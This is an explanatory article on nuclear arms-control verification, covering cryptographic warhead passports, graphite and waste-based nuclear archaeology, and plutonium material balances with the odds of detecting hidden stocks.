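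Sealed lists are more reliable when outsiders can count the objects themselves. *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, considers a state that promises, without a treaty, to limit its deployed silo-based missiles. The state would seal a declaration about its silos, and public random numbers would determine which ones it had to show were empty, with satellites observing. Missile silos are large and fixed, so a state would struggle to leave one off the list unnoticed. Outsiders cannot count warheads in storage this way.

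### A passport for every warhead

*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Daniil Zhukov, 2025) extends the sealed list into a running record. Each warhead has a "passport", to which its owner adds an entry whenever something happens to the warhead. The entry records the time, place, operation, personnel, status and the identity of certain components. It also contains the hash of the previous entry, so altering an earlier entry breaks the chain of hashes.

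For the United States and Russia, the scheme works like this:

1. The two sides agree on the rules that warhead movements must follow and exchange commitments to the initial record of every warhead.
2. When a warhead moves or undergoes maintenance, its owner writes a new entry and seals each field separately.
3. The owner computes a zkSNARK, a short zero-knowledge proof that the new entry follows from the previous one under the agreed rules.
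4. The other side checks the proof and stores the sealed entry.
5. At agreed intervals, each side picks some of the other's sealed entries and asks to see particular fields.

The rules describe normal handling. For instance, dismantlement must take place at a designated site. In one example, a rail journey from Trekhgorny to Komsomolsk-na-Amure must take between 72 and 80 hours. If a blizzard delays the train by a day, Russia cannot produce the usual proof. It has to flag an exception and explain it, and the United States can accept the explanation or take the matter to a joint commission.

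Opening a few fields can reveal information in fields that stay closed. For example, if the United States opens an entry to show maintenance at the Pantex plant in Texas, along with the entry's link to the previous one, Russia can infer that the previous entry also placed the warhead at Pantex, because the rules do not allow the warhead to have moved between the two entries.

The prototype takes about 37 minutes to prepare and compute each proof on a rented server, but the other side can check it in less than 0.04 seconds. To avoid relying on each other's cryptography, the two countries hash everything with both an American and a Russian function, and the seal holds as long as either function remains secure. Perry and Zhukov calculate that 10,000 entries a day for thirty years would take up about 22 gigabytes.

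The system can't detect warheads that a state never enters into it. Perry and Zhukov treat each country's own inventory database as the truth. They argue that a state has good reason to keep that database accurate, because errors could lead to lost or stolen weapons and a second, fake database would be costly and might conflict with foreign intelligence. This is persuasive about the database the state itself uses, but a state could keep an accurate database of 1,150 warheads and send the treaty system entries for only 1,000 of them. The other 150 would have no passports and generate no entries, so no proof would fail.

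### The closed system and its first count

Pomper, Moon and colleagues (2024), in *Nuclear Verification's Holy Grail*, propose closing this gap by fitting sensors to the vehicles, handling equipment and gates used in moving warheads. They observe that warheads in military hands move within what they call a closed system: only between certain sites, along approved routes, on dedicated trucks, railcars, cranes and forklifts. The sensors would store their data without transmitting it, so that nobody could use them to target a warhead, and the other side would see the data only after a delay, probably of at least 30 days. A suitable vehicle tracker costs about fifty dollars, before any work to make it tamper-proof.

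The sensors would provide a second record to check against the passports. When a crew moves a warhead from a truck to a railcar, the truck's route, the opening of its doors and the movements of the forklift should all match the time and place in the passport. A state that secretly moved a declared warhead would have to falsify several records and keep them consistent.

Pomper and colleagues also argue that warheads cannot remain safe and secure outside the system for long without specialised equipment and guards. This fairly describes how the American and Russian armed forces normally work, and Moon had managed US programmes to improve security at Russian warhead stores. But a government willing to break a treaty may well relax its own safety rules too. The National Academies thought a cheating state could keep hundreds of weapons in a building the size of a house, replace their short-lived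 parts without attracting attention and move them in commercial vans with no escort.

If warheads can survive outside the system, it matters a great deal whether all of them were inside when monitoring began. Pomper and colleagues acknowledge that their draft treaty text has no specific procedure for verifying the baseline. In an annex, they suggest a period in which no warhead or handling equipment may move. The two sides would exchange sealed lists dated to the first day of that period. Small teams would then visit the declared sites, install sensors and check the warheads, with additional inspections at suspicious places elsewhere.

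The freeze could last about two months. The annex provides for at least six teams, each working two weeks in every four and covering two or more sites a week. With three teams working at any time and each covering two sites a week, inspecting the 55 Russian sites in an earlier demonstration would take about nine weeks, and the annex treats 55 as a minimum. Neither country's armed forces would welcome being unable to move stored warheads for that long. The freeze would stop a state from showing the same warhead at two sites or moving undeclared warheads out of a declared store just before inspectors arrived, but it would not stop a state from moving warheads to the tunnel before the freeze began.

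Pomper and colleagues do consider a "shadow stockpile" that a state never declares. They rely mainly on satellites and inspections of suspicious sites to find it, and add a calculation about repeated risk. If each secret transfer of a warhead has a 5 per cent chance of detection, the chance that the other side catches at least one of *n* transfers is

1 − 0.95^*n*

which passes 50 per cent at the fourteenth. The 5 per cent is hypothetical, and the formula assumes that the state keeps moving warheads. If it moved them all before the agreement began and left them there, *n* would be zero and so would the result. Even if servicing the tunnel carried the same risk as a transfer, a state that sent a crew once a year would still have about an even chance of remaining undetected after thirteen years.

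A state could also keep undeclared warheads inside the system. Pomper and colleagues think a cheater's best option there would be to move an undeclared warhead with a declared one on every journey, so that the two have practically the same history and one passport seems to account for both. To catch this, inspectors would need detectors that can tell two warheads from one.

Each passport begins when the production complex transfers a warhead to the military and ends when the military sends it back to be taken apart. Inspectors could therefore get a better first count by starting with the plants' own records of these transfers and asking for a passport for every warhead that left and never returned. A state that had withheld 150 passports would fail this check unless it had also falsified the plants' records. Where those records are missing, or exist only as files that nobody can authenticate,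 inspectors have to look for evidence in the reactors and enrichment plants that made the plutonium and uranium.

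## How can past production of plutonium and enriched uranium be reconstructed?

A reactor that made plutonium for thirty years differs physically from one that ran for a year, even if the operating records of both are gone. Fetter (1993), in *Nuclear Archaeology*, proposed using such differences to check what states declare. He argued that inspectors can learn little from a plant's design, because its owner could have run it in many different ways, and that the records may be false. He therefore looked for evidence in the materials that plants leave behind, and found it in reactor cores and enrichment tails.

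### Neutrons in the graphite

In a reactor built to make plutonium, each uranium-235 atom that splits releases an average of about 2.4 neutrons. One of them splits another atom and keeps the reaction going. Uranium-238 captures roughly one more and turns into plutonium-239 within days, and other materials absorb the rest. The reactor makes about one gram of plutonium for every megawatt-day of heat.

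The permanent parts of a reactor's core absorb a small share of the neutrons, which turns some of the atoms in those parts into other isotopes. The number of altered atoms and the amount of plutonium made in the neighbouring fuel both grow with the neutron fluence, which is the total number of neutrons that have passed through each square centimetre over the reactor's life. Fetter suggested measuring long-lived radioactive isotopes, such as calcium-41 and nickel-59, at several dozen points in a core. He thought this could give the reactor's plutonium production to within about 10 per cent.

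Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, developed the idea into the graphite isotope ratio method, which works on reactors that use graphite to slow neutrons. *Establishing Confident Accounting for Russian Weapons Plutonium* (Wood, Reid and colleagues, 2002) lists thirteen Russian production reactors of this kind and nine American ones, all at the Hanford site in Washington State.

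*Graphite Isotope Ratio Method Development Report* (Reid, Morgan and colleagues, 1999) explains why the laboratory chose the graphite. Most of it stayed in place for the reactor's whole life, while operators routinely replaced control rods and coolant pipes, which therefore show only what happened after the last replacement. The graphite's carbon is a poor indicator of past operation because neutrons also turn nitrogen into carbon, but even highly purified graphite contains traces of other elements, such as titanium, boron and uranium, that can be used instead.

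Nobody knows how much of each impurity a given piece of graphite contained when it was new. Titanium ranged from 0.001 to 8.2 parts per million across grades of Hanford graphite, and concentrations vary even within one block. The laboratory therefore measures the ratio between two isotopes of the same element. For all but the lightest elements, this ratio starts at its natural value regardless of how the manufacturer purified the graphite.

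The method has five steps:

1. Inspectors cut small samples from known positions in the core, close to the fuel.
2. Chemists burn or dissolve the graphite and separate out the impurity.
3. A mass spectrometer, which sorts atoms by mass, measures the ratio of two of its isotopes.
4. Physicists use a computer model of the reactor to convert each ratio into grams of plutonium per centimetre of the fuel next to the sample.
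5. They fit a smooth curve through these local values and add up the plutonium over the whole core.

The fifth step matters because the neutrons are not spread evenly. The edge of the core has roughly a quarter as many as the centre, so a few samples from the middle would give far too high a total. *Estimation procedures and error analysis for inferring the total plutonium* (Heasler, Burr and colleagues, 2006) describes combining the neutron distribution that the reactor model predicts with more flexible curves, in case the true distribution differs.

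### Why the original concentration cancels out

If an isotope only captures neutrons and nothing replaces it, the number of atoms left is

*N* = *N*₀ · exp(−*σΦ*)

*N*₀ is the initial number of atoms and *Φ* is the fluence. The cross-section *σ* measures how readily an atom of the isotope captures a neutron. It has units of area, and physicists express it in barns (one barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres).

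For two isotopes of the same element, A and B, dividing one equation by the other gives

*R* = *R*₀ · exp(−(*σ*A − *σ*B)*Φ*)

*R* is the ratio of A to B today, and *R*₀ is the natural ratio. The absolute amounts have disappeared from the equation, so inspectors can solve it for the fluence:

*Φ* = ln(*R*₀/*R*) / (*σ*A − *σ*B)

Fetter's tables contain the figures for an example with nickel. Nickel-62 has a cross-section of 14.5 barns, and nickel-58 one of 4.6 barns. In nature there are 0.0526 atoms of nickel-62 for every atom of nickel-58. Suppose two pieces of graphite have each received a fluence of 10²² neutrons per square centimetre, and one contained three times as much nickel as the other:

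| | Piece with less nickel | Piece with more nickel |
|---|---|---|
| Nickel-58 atoms at the start | 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Nickel-62 atoms at the start | 52,600 | 157,800 |
| Nickel-58 atoms now | 955,000 | 2,865,000 |
| Nickel-62 atoms now | 45,500 | 136,500 |
| Ratio of nickel-62 to nickel-58 now | 0.0476 | 0.0476 |

An inspector who measures 0.0476 in either piece calculates ln(0.0526/0.0476) ÷ (9.9 × 10⁻²⁴), which comes to about 10²², the correct fluence.

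A real calculation is a little longer because neutrons also create some of the isotopes. For example, they turn titanium-48 into titanium-49, so the ratio between the two changes as titanium-48 disappears and titanium-49 builds up. The original amount of titanium still cancels out, since both changes are proportional to it.

In this example, the ratio has fallen by only about 9 per cent, so a 1 per cent error in measuring it would cause an error of about 10 per cent in the fluence. Inspectors need an element whose isotope ratio has changed a lot, but with enough of each isotope left to measure. Boron-10 captures neutrons so readily that hardly any remains after a few years in a high-power reactor, so boron suits reactors that ran briefly or at low power. Titanium is better for reactors that ran at high power for decades.

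### The blind test at Trawsfynydd

The laboratory tested the whole method between 1995 and 1997 at Trawsfynydd, a retired nuclear power station in Wales. Its reactors were British Magnox reactors, which use graphite, natural uranium fuel and carbon dioxide coolant. The team received 90 samples from the Unit II reactor, each about half a centimetre across and one centimetre long, and measured the ratio of titanium-49 to titanium-48. The operator, Nuclear Electric, supplied the reactor's design and operating history but withheld its plutonium figure. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Trawsfynydd Plutonium Estimate* confirms that the team worked without knowing the declared production.

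The team estimated that the reactor had made 3.63 tonnes of plutonium. *The Future of Nuclear Archaeology* (Wood, Reid and colleagues, 2014) gives the operator's declared figure as 3.633 tonnes. The earlier article by Wood and colleagues reports agreement to within 0.3 per cent.

The method is not normally this accurate. The team calculated a standard error of 5.2 per cent, or about 0.19 tonnes, which means that roughly a third of such estimates should miss by more than that and only about one in twenty should come within 0.3 per cent of the true figure. Either the team was lucky or its error calculation was too pessimistic, and it is impossible to tell which from a single test. The declared figure came from fuel reprocessing records, which also contain errors.

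Unlike Nuclear Electric, a state with plutonium to hide might also have a reason to mislead investigators about how its reactor had run. But the method does not require a detailed operating history, according to Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *A Graphite Isotope Ratio Method* (2004), though having one can reduce the error.

### How large the errors are

In 2002, Wood and colleagues estimated how much this information would reduce the error. They expected a standard error of 7 per cent with about 30 well-placed samples, a single indicator element and very little knowledge of the reactor, assuming that inspectors knew the graphite temperature only to within a range of 400 degrees Celsius. With more realistic knowledge of the Russian reactors, the expected error fell to 2.55 per cent.

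These figures apply to the plutonium made in the reactor. A state can use only the plutonium that it separates from the spent fuel, and reprocessing plants lose some. Between 95 and 99 per cent might come through, depending on the plant and the batch, and the Hanford experience suggests that this adds an uncertainty of 1 to 2 per cent. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so with 2 per cent for reprocessing the totals are:

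| Case | Error in plutonium made | Error in plutonium separated |
|---|---|---|
| Little known about the reactor | 7% | 7.3% |
| Trawsfynydd test | 5.2% | 5.6% |
| Reactor well understood | 2.55% | 3.2% |

A reasonable range for one reactor is therefore 3 to 7 per cent. In their 2014 article, Wood and colleagues claim standard errors below 2 per cent for well-characterised graphite reactors, but use the 2.55 per cent figure to calculate what the method could achieve in Russia.

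If a state had several reactors, the errors in their individual estimates would partly cancel. Thirteen independent estimates with an error of 5 per cent each would give a total with an error of about 1.4 per cent, assuming the reactors made similar amounts. For Russia, Wood and colleagues list reactors that made a total of about 145 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium, and calculate that sampling them would give this total to within about 1.5 tonnes. The estimate they start from, made without sampling, has an uncertainty of 8 tonnes.

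The figure of 1.5 tonnes assumes that the errors in the estimates for different reactors are unrelated. They may not be, since inspectors would probably use the same computer model and nuclear data throughout, and several reactors may have sent their fuel to the same reprocessing plant. If every estimate were wrong in the same direction by its full standard error, the errors would add up to 4.7 tonnes. The true uncertainty probably lies between these two figures, and even 1.5 tonnes of plutonium is enough for many warheads.

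The Russian reactors also have more complicated histories than the one at Trawsfynydd. In some, fuel melted or coolant leaked into the graphite, which may have contaminated it. In many, operators replaced the graphite that lines the fuel tubes, so samples from the lining would not cover the earlier years. Wood and colleagues regard these problems as serious but manageable. Russian scientists sampled the graphite in three reactors at Seversk between 1996 and 2000, mainly to plan the reactors' dismantling. The samples suggested that the graphite contains usable impurities.

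### Contaminated samples

Contamination can also come from outside the reactor. Reid and colleagues tested whether the uranium in graphite could serve as an indicator for reactors that had run only briefly. They placed ten samples in a research reactor at the University of Missouri and compared the results with wires that measured the fluence directly. Uranium proved useful because it provides six ratios, three between uranium isotopes and three between isotopes of the plutonium that forms from it. In the eight samples kept in the analysis, the measured ratios agreed well with the calculated ones.

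The team rejected the other two because the uranium and plutonium in them did not fit the rest, and concluded that stray uranium had got into them. Work with uranium near the storage area had already contaminated two of the three varieties of graphite considered for the experiment, and machining the surfaces did not remove the contamination.

A state could deliberately add material to the core to shift a ratio towards the value it wants. Reid and colleagues argue that using several ratios from the same impurity makes this harder, because the added material would have to shift all of them consistently. Using several elements would make it harder still.

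### Reactors without graphite

Heavy-water reactors slow neutrons with water that contains a heavy form of hydrogen, so they have no graphite to sample. They have played a larger part in the newer weapon programmes of Israel, India and Pakistan. In *Nuclear Archaeology for Heavy-Water-Moderated Plutonium Production Reactors*, Gasner and Glaser (2011) propose sampling the calandria, the vessel that holds the heavy water. Fuel tubes run through it, so inspectors could find metal close to the fuel throughout the core.

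The calandria in heavy-water reactors is typically made of an aluminium alloy. Gasner and Glaser had a historic piece of reactor aluminium analysed and found about 200 parts per million of titanium and 2 of boron. They then simulated NRX, a Canadian reactor. India built a copy of NRX and used it to make the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test. Fluences can be much higher in heavy-water reactors than in graphite ones. A high fluence quickly uses up the boron-10, so chlorine, calcium, titanium and nickel are better indicators.

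Gasner and Glaser also suggest that inspectors with few samples could measure the average fluence along one fuel channel and use a model of the whole core to convert it into a total for the reactor. In the simulation, an average of 4 × 10²² neutrons per square centimetre in one ring of channels corresponded to 264 kilograms of plutonium over the reactor's life. Each further channel would provide another estimate, and comparing the estimates would reduce the error. Gasner and Glaser said the approach still needed a field test. Wood and colleagues date a first proof of principle on heavy-water reactors to 2012, but the method has had no full-scale blind test like the one in Wales.

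Heavy-water reactors are also a problem because they can make tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen used in many nuclear weapons. Operators make it by placing lithium in the reactor to absorb neutrons that could otherwise have made plutonium. Fetter thought it virtually impossible to tell from the fluence which of the two a reactor had produced. Inspectors could check only whether the declared amounts of both were consistent with the fluence.

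A state could use this to hide plutonium production. One neutron makes one atom of either material, and a plutonium atom weighs about 80 times as much as a tritium atom. By falsely claiming to have made 100 grams of tritium, a state could account for the neutrons that went into 8 kilograms of plutonium. Inspectors could not insist on seeing the tritium, because half of it decays about every twelve years. In 2018, De Troullioud de Lanversin, Göttsche and Glaser studied how to distinguish the two kinds of production.

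### Uranium-234 in the tails

Fetter considered the tails from enrichment plants because these plants have no core that neutrons could alter. The uranium-235 content of the tails alone does not show what a plant was making. A tonne of tails with 0.2 per cent uranium-235 could be left over from making about 5.5 kilograms of HEU at 93 per cent or about 220 kilograms of reactor fuel at 3 per cent.

Natural uranium also contains about 54 parts per million of uranium-234. This isotope is lighter than uranium-235, so enrichment moves it into the product even more readily. Making HEU takes a longer chain of enriching stages than making reactor fuel, and slightly less uranium-234 remains in the tails. Fetter calculated its concentration for tails with 0.2 per cent uranium-235:

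| Uranium-235 in the product | Uranium-234 in the tails (parts per million) | Ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-234 in the tails |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.27 | 242 |
| 3% (reactor fuel) | 7.19 | 278 |
| 20% (lower limit of HEU) | 6.52 | 307 |
| 90% (weapon-grade) | 6.41 | 312 |

The ratio for weapon-grade uranium is about 12 per cent higher than for reactor fuel, a difference that a mass spectrometer can easily detect, but less than 2 per cent higher than for uranium enriched to 20 per cent. The test can therefore help catch a state that claims to have made only reactor fuel, but it is much less useful against one that admits to making HEU and understates how highly enriched it was.

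The 12 per cent difference is also less reliable than it looks. The uranium-234 content of natural ore can vary by more than 10 per cent between sources, so tails from making reactor fuel could resemble tails from making HEU if the ore came from different mines. Inspectors could correct for this with samples of the ore or the enriched product. If a plant produced reactor fuel and HEU at the same time, as large American plants did, the ratio in its tails lies between the two and is consistent with many production histories. Uranium recovered from spent fuel adds other isotopes, so inspectors would also need to know how much of it the plant used.

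A state could also hide the tails. Fetter calculated that concealing a tenth of American HEU production would require hiding 100,000 tonnes of them, but the tails from one significant quantity of HEU weigh about 5 tonnes at the same 0.2 per cent uranium-235 and would fit inside a single American storage cylinder. Inspectors might still notice a gap in the enrichment dates, which they can determine by measuring the elements that uranium decays into after it leaves the plant.

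### Why HEU is harder than plutonium

By 2014, methods for reconstructing HEU production were far behind those for plutonium. Wood and colleagues write that their laboratory's first study found no readily usable traces of HEU production, so it put its resources into plutonium instead. The need was arguably greater for HEU. They cite an estimate that Russia had produced about 1,250 tonnes, with an uncertainty of 120 tonnes.

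Most of this uncertainty comes from not knowing how much enrichment the plants did. Engineers measure this in separative work units, which measure the effort of separating isotopes, regardless of the technology. The estimate for Russia is 400 million units, give or take 5 per cent, and that 5 per cent alone corresponds to about 100 tonnes of HEU. Knowing the exact uranium-235 content of all the tails would reduce the total uncertainty by only 7 to 10 tonnes. Even if inspectors knew that content exactly and the separative work to within 1 per cent, about 20 tonnes of uncertainty would remain.

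Past separative work is difficult to measure because uranium passes through an enrichment plant as a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and leaves only thin deposits in the plant's many separate machines. The amount deposited depends on chemistry that can vary across the plant and over time. The same equipment can also make reactor fuel in one year and HEU in another. In a graphite reactor, by contrast, the core stays in place and accumulates changes from neutrons throughout its life.

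Gaseous diffusion plants, which push the gas through porous barriers, have produced more than 1,000 tonnes of HEU. Wood and colleagues mention a proposal to estimate their production from uranyl fluoride, a solid that forms from the gas and settles on the equipment. For centrifuges, which spin the gas to separate the isotopes, the laboratory had begun to study the corroded layer that the gas leaves on metal parts. In one experiment, researchers exposed a piece of metal to two batches of depleted uranium in turn and could tell them apart by depth. But the layer may eventually stop growing, in which case it would hold little evidence of later production. Neither approach had an established margin of error.

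### Reading the waste from reprocessing

A reprocessing plant dissolves spent fuel to extract plutonium, and the leftover liquid contains most of the other elements formed in the reactor. States may store this waste for decades, so inspectors might be able to sample it even after a state has dismantled the reactor. In 1992 the IAEA used a few isotopes in North Korean waste to show that the country's declaration was wrong.

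Göttsche (2024), in *Nuclear archaeology to assess fissile-material inventories for nuclear safety and security*, asks how much more inspectors could learn from a larger set of isotopes. In his hypothetical case, a state declares one production campaign and hides another:

| | Declared campaign | Hidden campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Time before the inspection | 10 years | 30 years |
| Burnup | 1.8 megawatt-days per kilogram | 0.8 megawatt-days per kilogram |
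| Plutonium-239 in the plutonium | 92% | 96% |
| Share of the mixed waste | 40% | 60% |

Burnup is the energy the reactor extracted from each kilogram of fuel. Low burnup yields less plutonium, but the plutonium is better for weapons. The waste from both campaigns is in the same tank, so a sample shows only the mixture.

Inspectors measure caesium-137, strontium-90, europium-154, molybdenum-95 and neodymium-142 in the waste. The first three decay at known rates, which helps to date the waste. Over thirty years, caesium-137 falls by half and europium-154 by about nine-tenths. Molybdenum-95 and neodymium-142 do not decay, so their amounts depend on the burnup and not on the waste's age.

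Working back from the mixture to the two campaigns takes a statistical method based on Bayes' rule:

*p*(history | waste) ∝ *p*(waste | history) × *p*(history)

The last term, called the prior, is how plausible inspectors considered a given history before they measured anything. The term before it is the probability of finding this waste if that history were true, and inspectors calculate it by simulating the reactor. The left-hand side, the posterior, is their updated view. A computer tries tens of thousands of possible histories, concentrating on those that would have produced waste like the sample.

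Göttsche first allowed any burnup from 0 to 3 megawatt-days per kilogram and any age up to 50 years for both campaigns. The calculation recovered both burnups, both ages and the proportions of the mixture. He then assumed that the state had described its declared campaign truthfully, and limited that campaign to a burnup of 1.7 to 1.9 megawatt-days per kilogram and an age of 9 to 11 years. This reduced the uncertainty about the hidden campaign by roughly 30 to 50 per cent, because there were then fewer ways to explain the rest of the waste.

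The case was deliberately simple, and both the waste and the reactor were simulated. Göttsche allowed for errors of 5 per cent in each isotope. Real inspectors would also have to consider that their model might not match the reactor, or that the tank might hold waste from more campaigns than they had assumed.

### Five or six batches from North Korea

*Reconstructing North Korea's Plutonium Production History with Bayesian Inference-Based Reprocessing Waste Analysis* (Jung, Bosse and Göttsche, 2025) simulates a harder problem based on North Korea's graphite reactor at Yongbyon, which has produced plutonium since 1986. Outsiders do not know whether the operators replaced its first load of fuel in 1989 or left it in until 1994, so the reactor used either five or six loads up to 2018.

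Jung and colleagues assumed that the waste from every load went into one tank. They simulated samples for both histories and tried to recover the burnup of each load and the time since its removal. They used an algorithm to choose eight isotope ratios that should respond to the very low burnups at Yongbyon, where an earlier set of ratios had sometimes failed. As in Göttsche's example, they assumed a 5 per cent error in each ratio. Eight measurements cannot by themselves determine ten or twelve unknowns, so the prior information mattered a great deal.

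They tried three kinds of prior on the history with five loads:

- With realistic priors, based on what outsiders already know from sources such as satellite images, the waste added little. For most loads, every value that had seemed plausible before remained about equally plausible.
- With much wider priors, the calculation found the correct burnup for all five loads, but it could not determine when the fuel had left the reactor.
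- With priors that set the burnups too high, the results piled up at the lowest values allowed. Inspectors who saw this pattern would know that something was wrong with their assumptions, or with the declaration behind them, and in which direction the truth lay.

A separate comparison correctly identified the true history both when it had five loads and when it had six.

The effect on the estimated plutonium total was modest. Before looking at the waste, Jung and colleagues put total production at 81 ± 3 kilograms. Afterwards, their estimate was 79 ± 2 kilograms if the first fuel load had stayed in the reactor until 1994, and 83 ± 3 kilograms if the operators had replaced it earlier. On this evidence, the method is better at exposing a false history than at narrowing an estimate that is already good. It could still miss a false declaration whose figures were close to the truth, and the researchers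 did not consider whether operators had replaced only part of the fuel.

Jung has since begun to test the method on measurements from real reactors. In DPG's *Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2026), part of the programme for a German Physical Society meeting, he reports correctly reconstructing how a Magnox-type reactor and a pressurised-water reactor had operated, using data from SFCOMPO, a database of spent-fuel measurements. This partly answers the objection that the earlier results came entirely from simulations. But spent fuel of known origin is easier to interpret than a tank of mixed waste, and Jung describes the work as first steps towards validation.

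### What inspectors would still need

All of these methods require the state to let inspectors take samples, and some of the best places to take them are disappearing. At Hanford, the US government has been sealing old reactors inside protective shells, which it calls cocooning. Wood and colleagues wrote in 2014 that sampling a reactor would cost much less before cocooning, and that only about a year remained to do so at the KE reactor. Where a state has already dismantled a reactor, inspectors may have only the waste to sample, and that can be difficult too. Some American tanks contain sludge and solids in places that equipment cannot easily reach.

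The United States practised the techniques in a joint exercise with Canada in 2021, and in 2022 American and British specialists practised them by cutting graphite samples from a retired Magnox reactor. But Göttsche found no mention of nuclear archaeology in any government's published account of its own plutonium or HEU. In an article written mostly in 2020 and 2021, he expected the methods to need at least another decade of development and testing.

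Knowing exactly how much material a state produced would not show how much it has left. A state could declare everything its reactors made but exaggerate how much it lost in waste or used in tests. Even honest governments find these losses hard to measure. In 1996 the United States estimated that 3.4 tonnes of its plutonium had gone into waste, and later assessments put the figure at 12.7 tonnes, partly because officials had reclassified some material as waste. Göttsche therefore calls for measurements at waste stores and former test sites as well. He also wants inspectors to check the evidence from graphite, waste, tails and records against one another.

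This evidence would not cover a reactor unknown to inspectors. If its operators sent the spent fuel to a declared reprocessing plant, unexplained isotopes might turn up in the waste there. If they reprocessed it at a second secret site and kept the waste in a separate tank, inspectors could sample every declared reactor, confirm the state's plutonium figure for each, and still miss the secret production.

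## How much material could stay hidden after the best accounting?

Once inspectors trust their reconstruction of how much plutonium a state produced, they can draw up a material balance to work out how much it should still have. They add up everything the state made or acquired, subtract what it used, lost, gave away or threw away, and compare the answer with the stock they can measure. The gap between the two is the inventory difference.

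The gap is rarely zero, even when a government does the sums for its own purposes. The best-documented example is American. The U.S. Department of Energy's *The United States Plutonium Balance, 1944-2009* (2012) has the following entries, grouped here into fewer lines:

| Entry | Tonnes of plutonium |
|---|---|
| Made in government reactors | 104.1 |
| Received from other countries and US industry | 7.6 |
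| Used in war and in nuclear tests | −3.4 |
| Lost to radioactive decay, or consumed in reactors | −1.8 |
| Thrown away as waste | −7.8 |
| Sent to other countries and US industry | −1.0 |
| Classified transactions and rounding | +0.1 |
| **Stock implied by the records** | **97.8** |
| **Actual stock, September 2009** | **95.4** |
| **Inventory difference** | **2.4** |

The missing 2.4 tonnes are about 2 per cent of everything the United States acquired, but they equal 300 significant quantities, or enough for 600 warheads at an assumed 4 kilograms each.

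The National Academies attribute the gap to errors in measurement and bookkeeping, overestimates of how much plutonium the reactors made, and underestimates of how much went into the waste. The gap doesn't mean that anyone stole or hid plutonium, and Göttsche writes in *Nuclear archaeology to assess fissile-material inventories for nuclear safety and security* that it is unclear whether any of the missing material ever existed.

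### What went into the waste

The difference fell from 2.8 tonnes in 1994 to 2.4 tonnes in 2009 because clean-up crews found some of the missing material. They recovered 0.3 tonnes while closing Rocky Flats, a Colorado plant that made plutonium parts for weapons, and 0.1 tonnes at Hanford.

Much of the rest of the Rocky Flats shortfall is probably buried in Idaho. Between 1954 and 1970, the plant sent solid waste there and recorded 333 kilograms of plutonium in it. In 1995, the two sites reviewed the shipments together and raised the figure to 1,101 kilograms. The figure for 1960 alone rose from 4.4 to 70.3 kilograms. When the waste was shipped, the plant's staff had only limited means of measuring what was in a container. The department has not yet entered the extra 769 kilograms in its balance. Doing so would remove most of the 0.9 tonnes still missing at Rocky Flats.

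Estimates of the plutonium in waste across the whole country have risen as well. Robert Alvarez, who advised the Secretary of Energy during the 1990s, argues in *Plutonium Wastes from the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Complex* (2011) that the true amount is much larger than the 3.4 tonnes estimated in 1996. A preliminary version of the paper, from the Institute for Policy Studies, a Washington think tank, puts it at 12.7 tonnes. According to Göttsche, 3.7 of those 12.7 tonnes were already in the accounts, but not as waste.

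The department never adopted the figure of 12.7 tonnes. Its 2012 balance has 7.8 tonnes of waste, and its separate estimate of what the waste sites contain comes to 9.7 tonnes, which it says has a wide margin of uncertainty. The three figures don't cover exactly the same waste, but it is instructive to put each of them into the balance:

| Plutonium in waste (tonnes) | Stock implied by the records (tonnes) | Compared with the actual 95.4 tonnes |
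|---|---|---|
| 7.8 | 97.8 | 2.4 missing |
| 9.7 | 95.9 | 0.5 missing |
| 12.7 | 92.9 | 2.5 too many |

If the highest estimate of plutonium in waste is correct, the United States has more plutonium than its records account for. Its reactors would most likely have made more than the operators recorded. In a preliminary study, Alvarez estimated this extra production at 0.4 to 3 tonnes.

A foreign inspector looking at such a balance could not tell which row was right without sampling the waste, which can be slow. One crib at Hanford, a structure that let liquid waste drain into the soil, may have contained 150 kilograms of plutonium instead of the 27 previously assumed. Plutonium left at test sites is no easier to account for. Around 2012, a survey team in Kazakhstan found plutonium in five new areas of the former Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk, in some cases enough for a weapon.

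The American HEU accounts have a similar gap. *Highly Enriched Uranium*, the department's history of its stock up to 1996, reports that the United States acquired 864.4 tonnes of uranium-235 in HEU, with an inventory difference of 3.2 tonnes, or about 130 significant quantities. The department enters the 3.2 tonnes as a removal, alongside nuclear tests and shipments abroad. This makes the calculated stock equal the actual stock of 620.3 tonnes, so the match is not evidence that the other entries are right.

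When the department repeated the calculation for all the uranium in the HEU, not just the uranium-235, the stock was 9.6 tonnes larger than the records implied. The department's best explanation is that one plant had no figures for the amount of less-enriched uranium it had blended into its HEU before 1976. British records were worse, because many from the early years no longer existed and some of the surviving figures were rounded or had no unit of mass.

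### Why a cheat cannot use the whole margin

Even if inspectors know a stock only to within 2 tonnes, its owner cannot assume that hiding 2 tonnes is safe. The National Academies call that assumption a common misperception and give an example to correct it.

A hypothetical state has 100 tonnes of fissile material. Inspectors don't know the total, so they calculate an estimate, *E*, from records, samples and measurements. Their methods give an estimate within 2 tonnes of the true amount 95 per cent of the time. The state hides *h* tonnes and declares the rest. The inspectors object if the declaration is more than 2 tonnes below *E*.

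Assume that the errors follow a normal distribution, the usual bell curve. In a normal distribution, 95 per cent of results lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the average, so here the standard deviation is 2/1.96, or about 1.02 tonnes. The state escapes if

100 − *h* ≥ *E* − 2

which is the same as *E* ≤ 102 − *h*. Since *E* is centred on 100, the probability of this is

*P*(escape) = Φ((2 − *h*) / 1.02)

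where Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *z* standard deviations above its average. For an omission of 0.4 tonnes, *z* is 1.6/1.02, or 1.57, and Φ(1.57) is 0.94. The same formula gives the other rows:

| Tonnes hidden | Warheads at 4 kg of plutonium each | Chance of escaping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 97.5% |
| 0.4 | 100 | 94% |
| 1 | 250 | 84% |
| 2 | 500 | 50% |
| 3 | 750 | 16% |
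| 4 | 1,000 | 2.5% |

A state that hides the full 2 tonnes escapes detection only if the inspectors' estimate is no higher than the true amount, which has a 50 percent chance of happening. The state must decide how much to hide before it sees the estimate. The National Academies conclude that it could be highly confident of escaping detection only if it hid no more than about a fifth of the margin, or 0.4 tonnes in this example.

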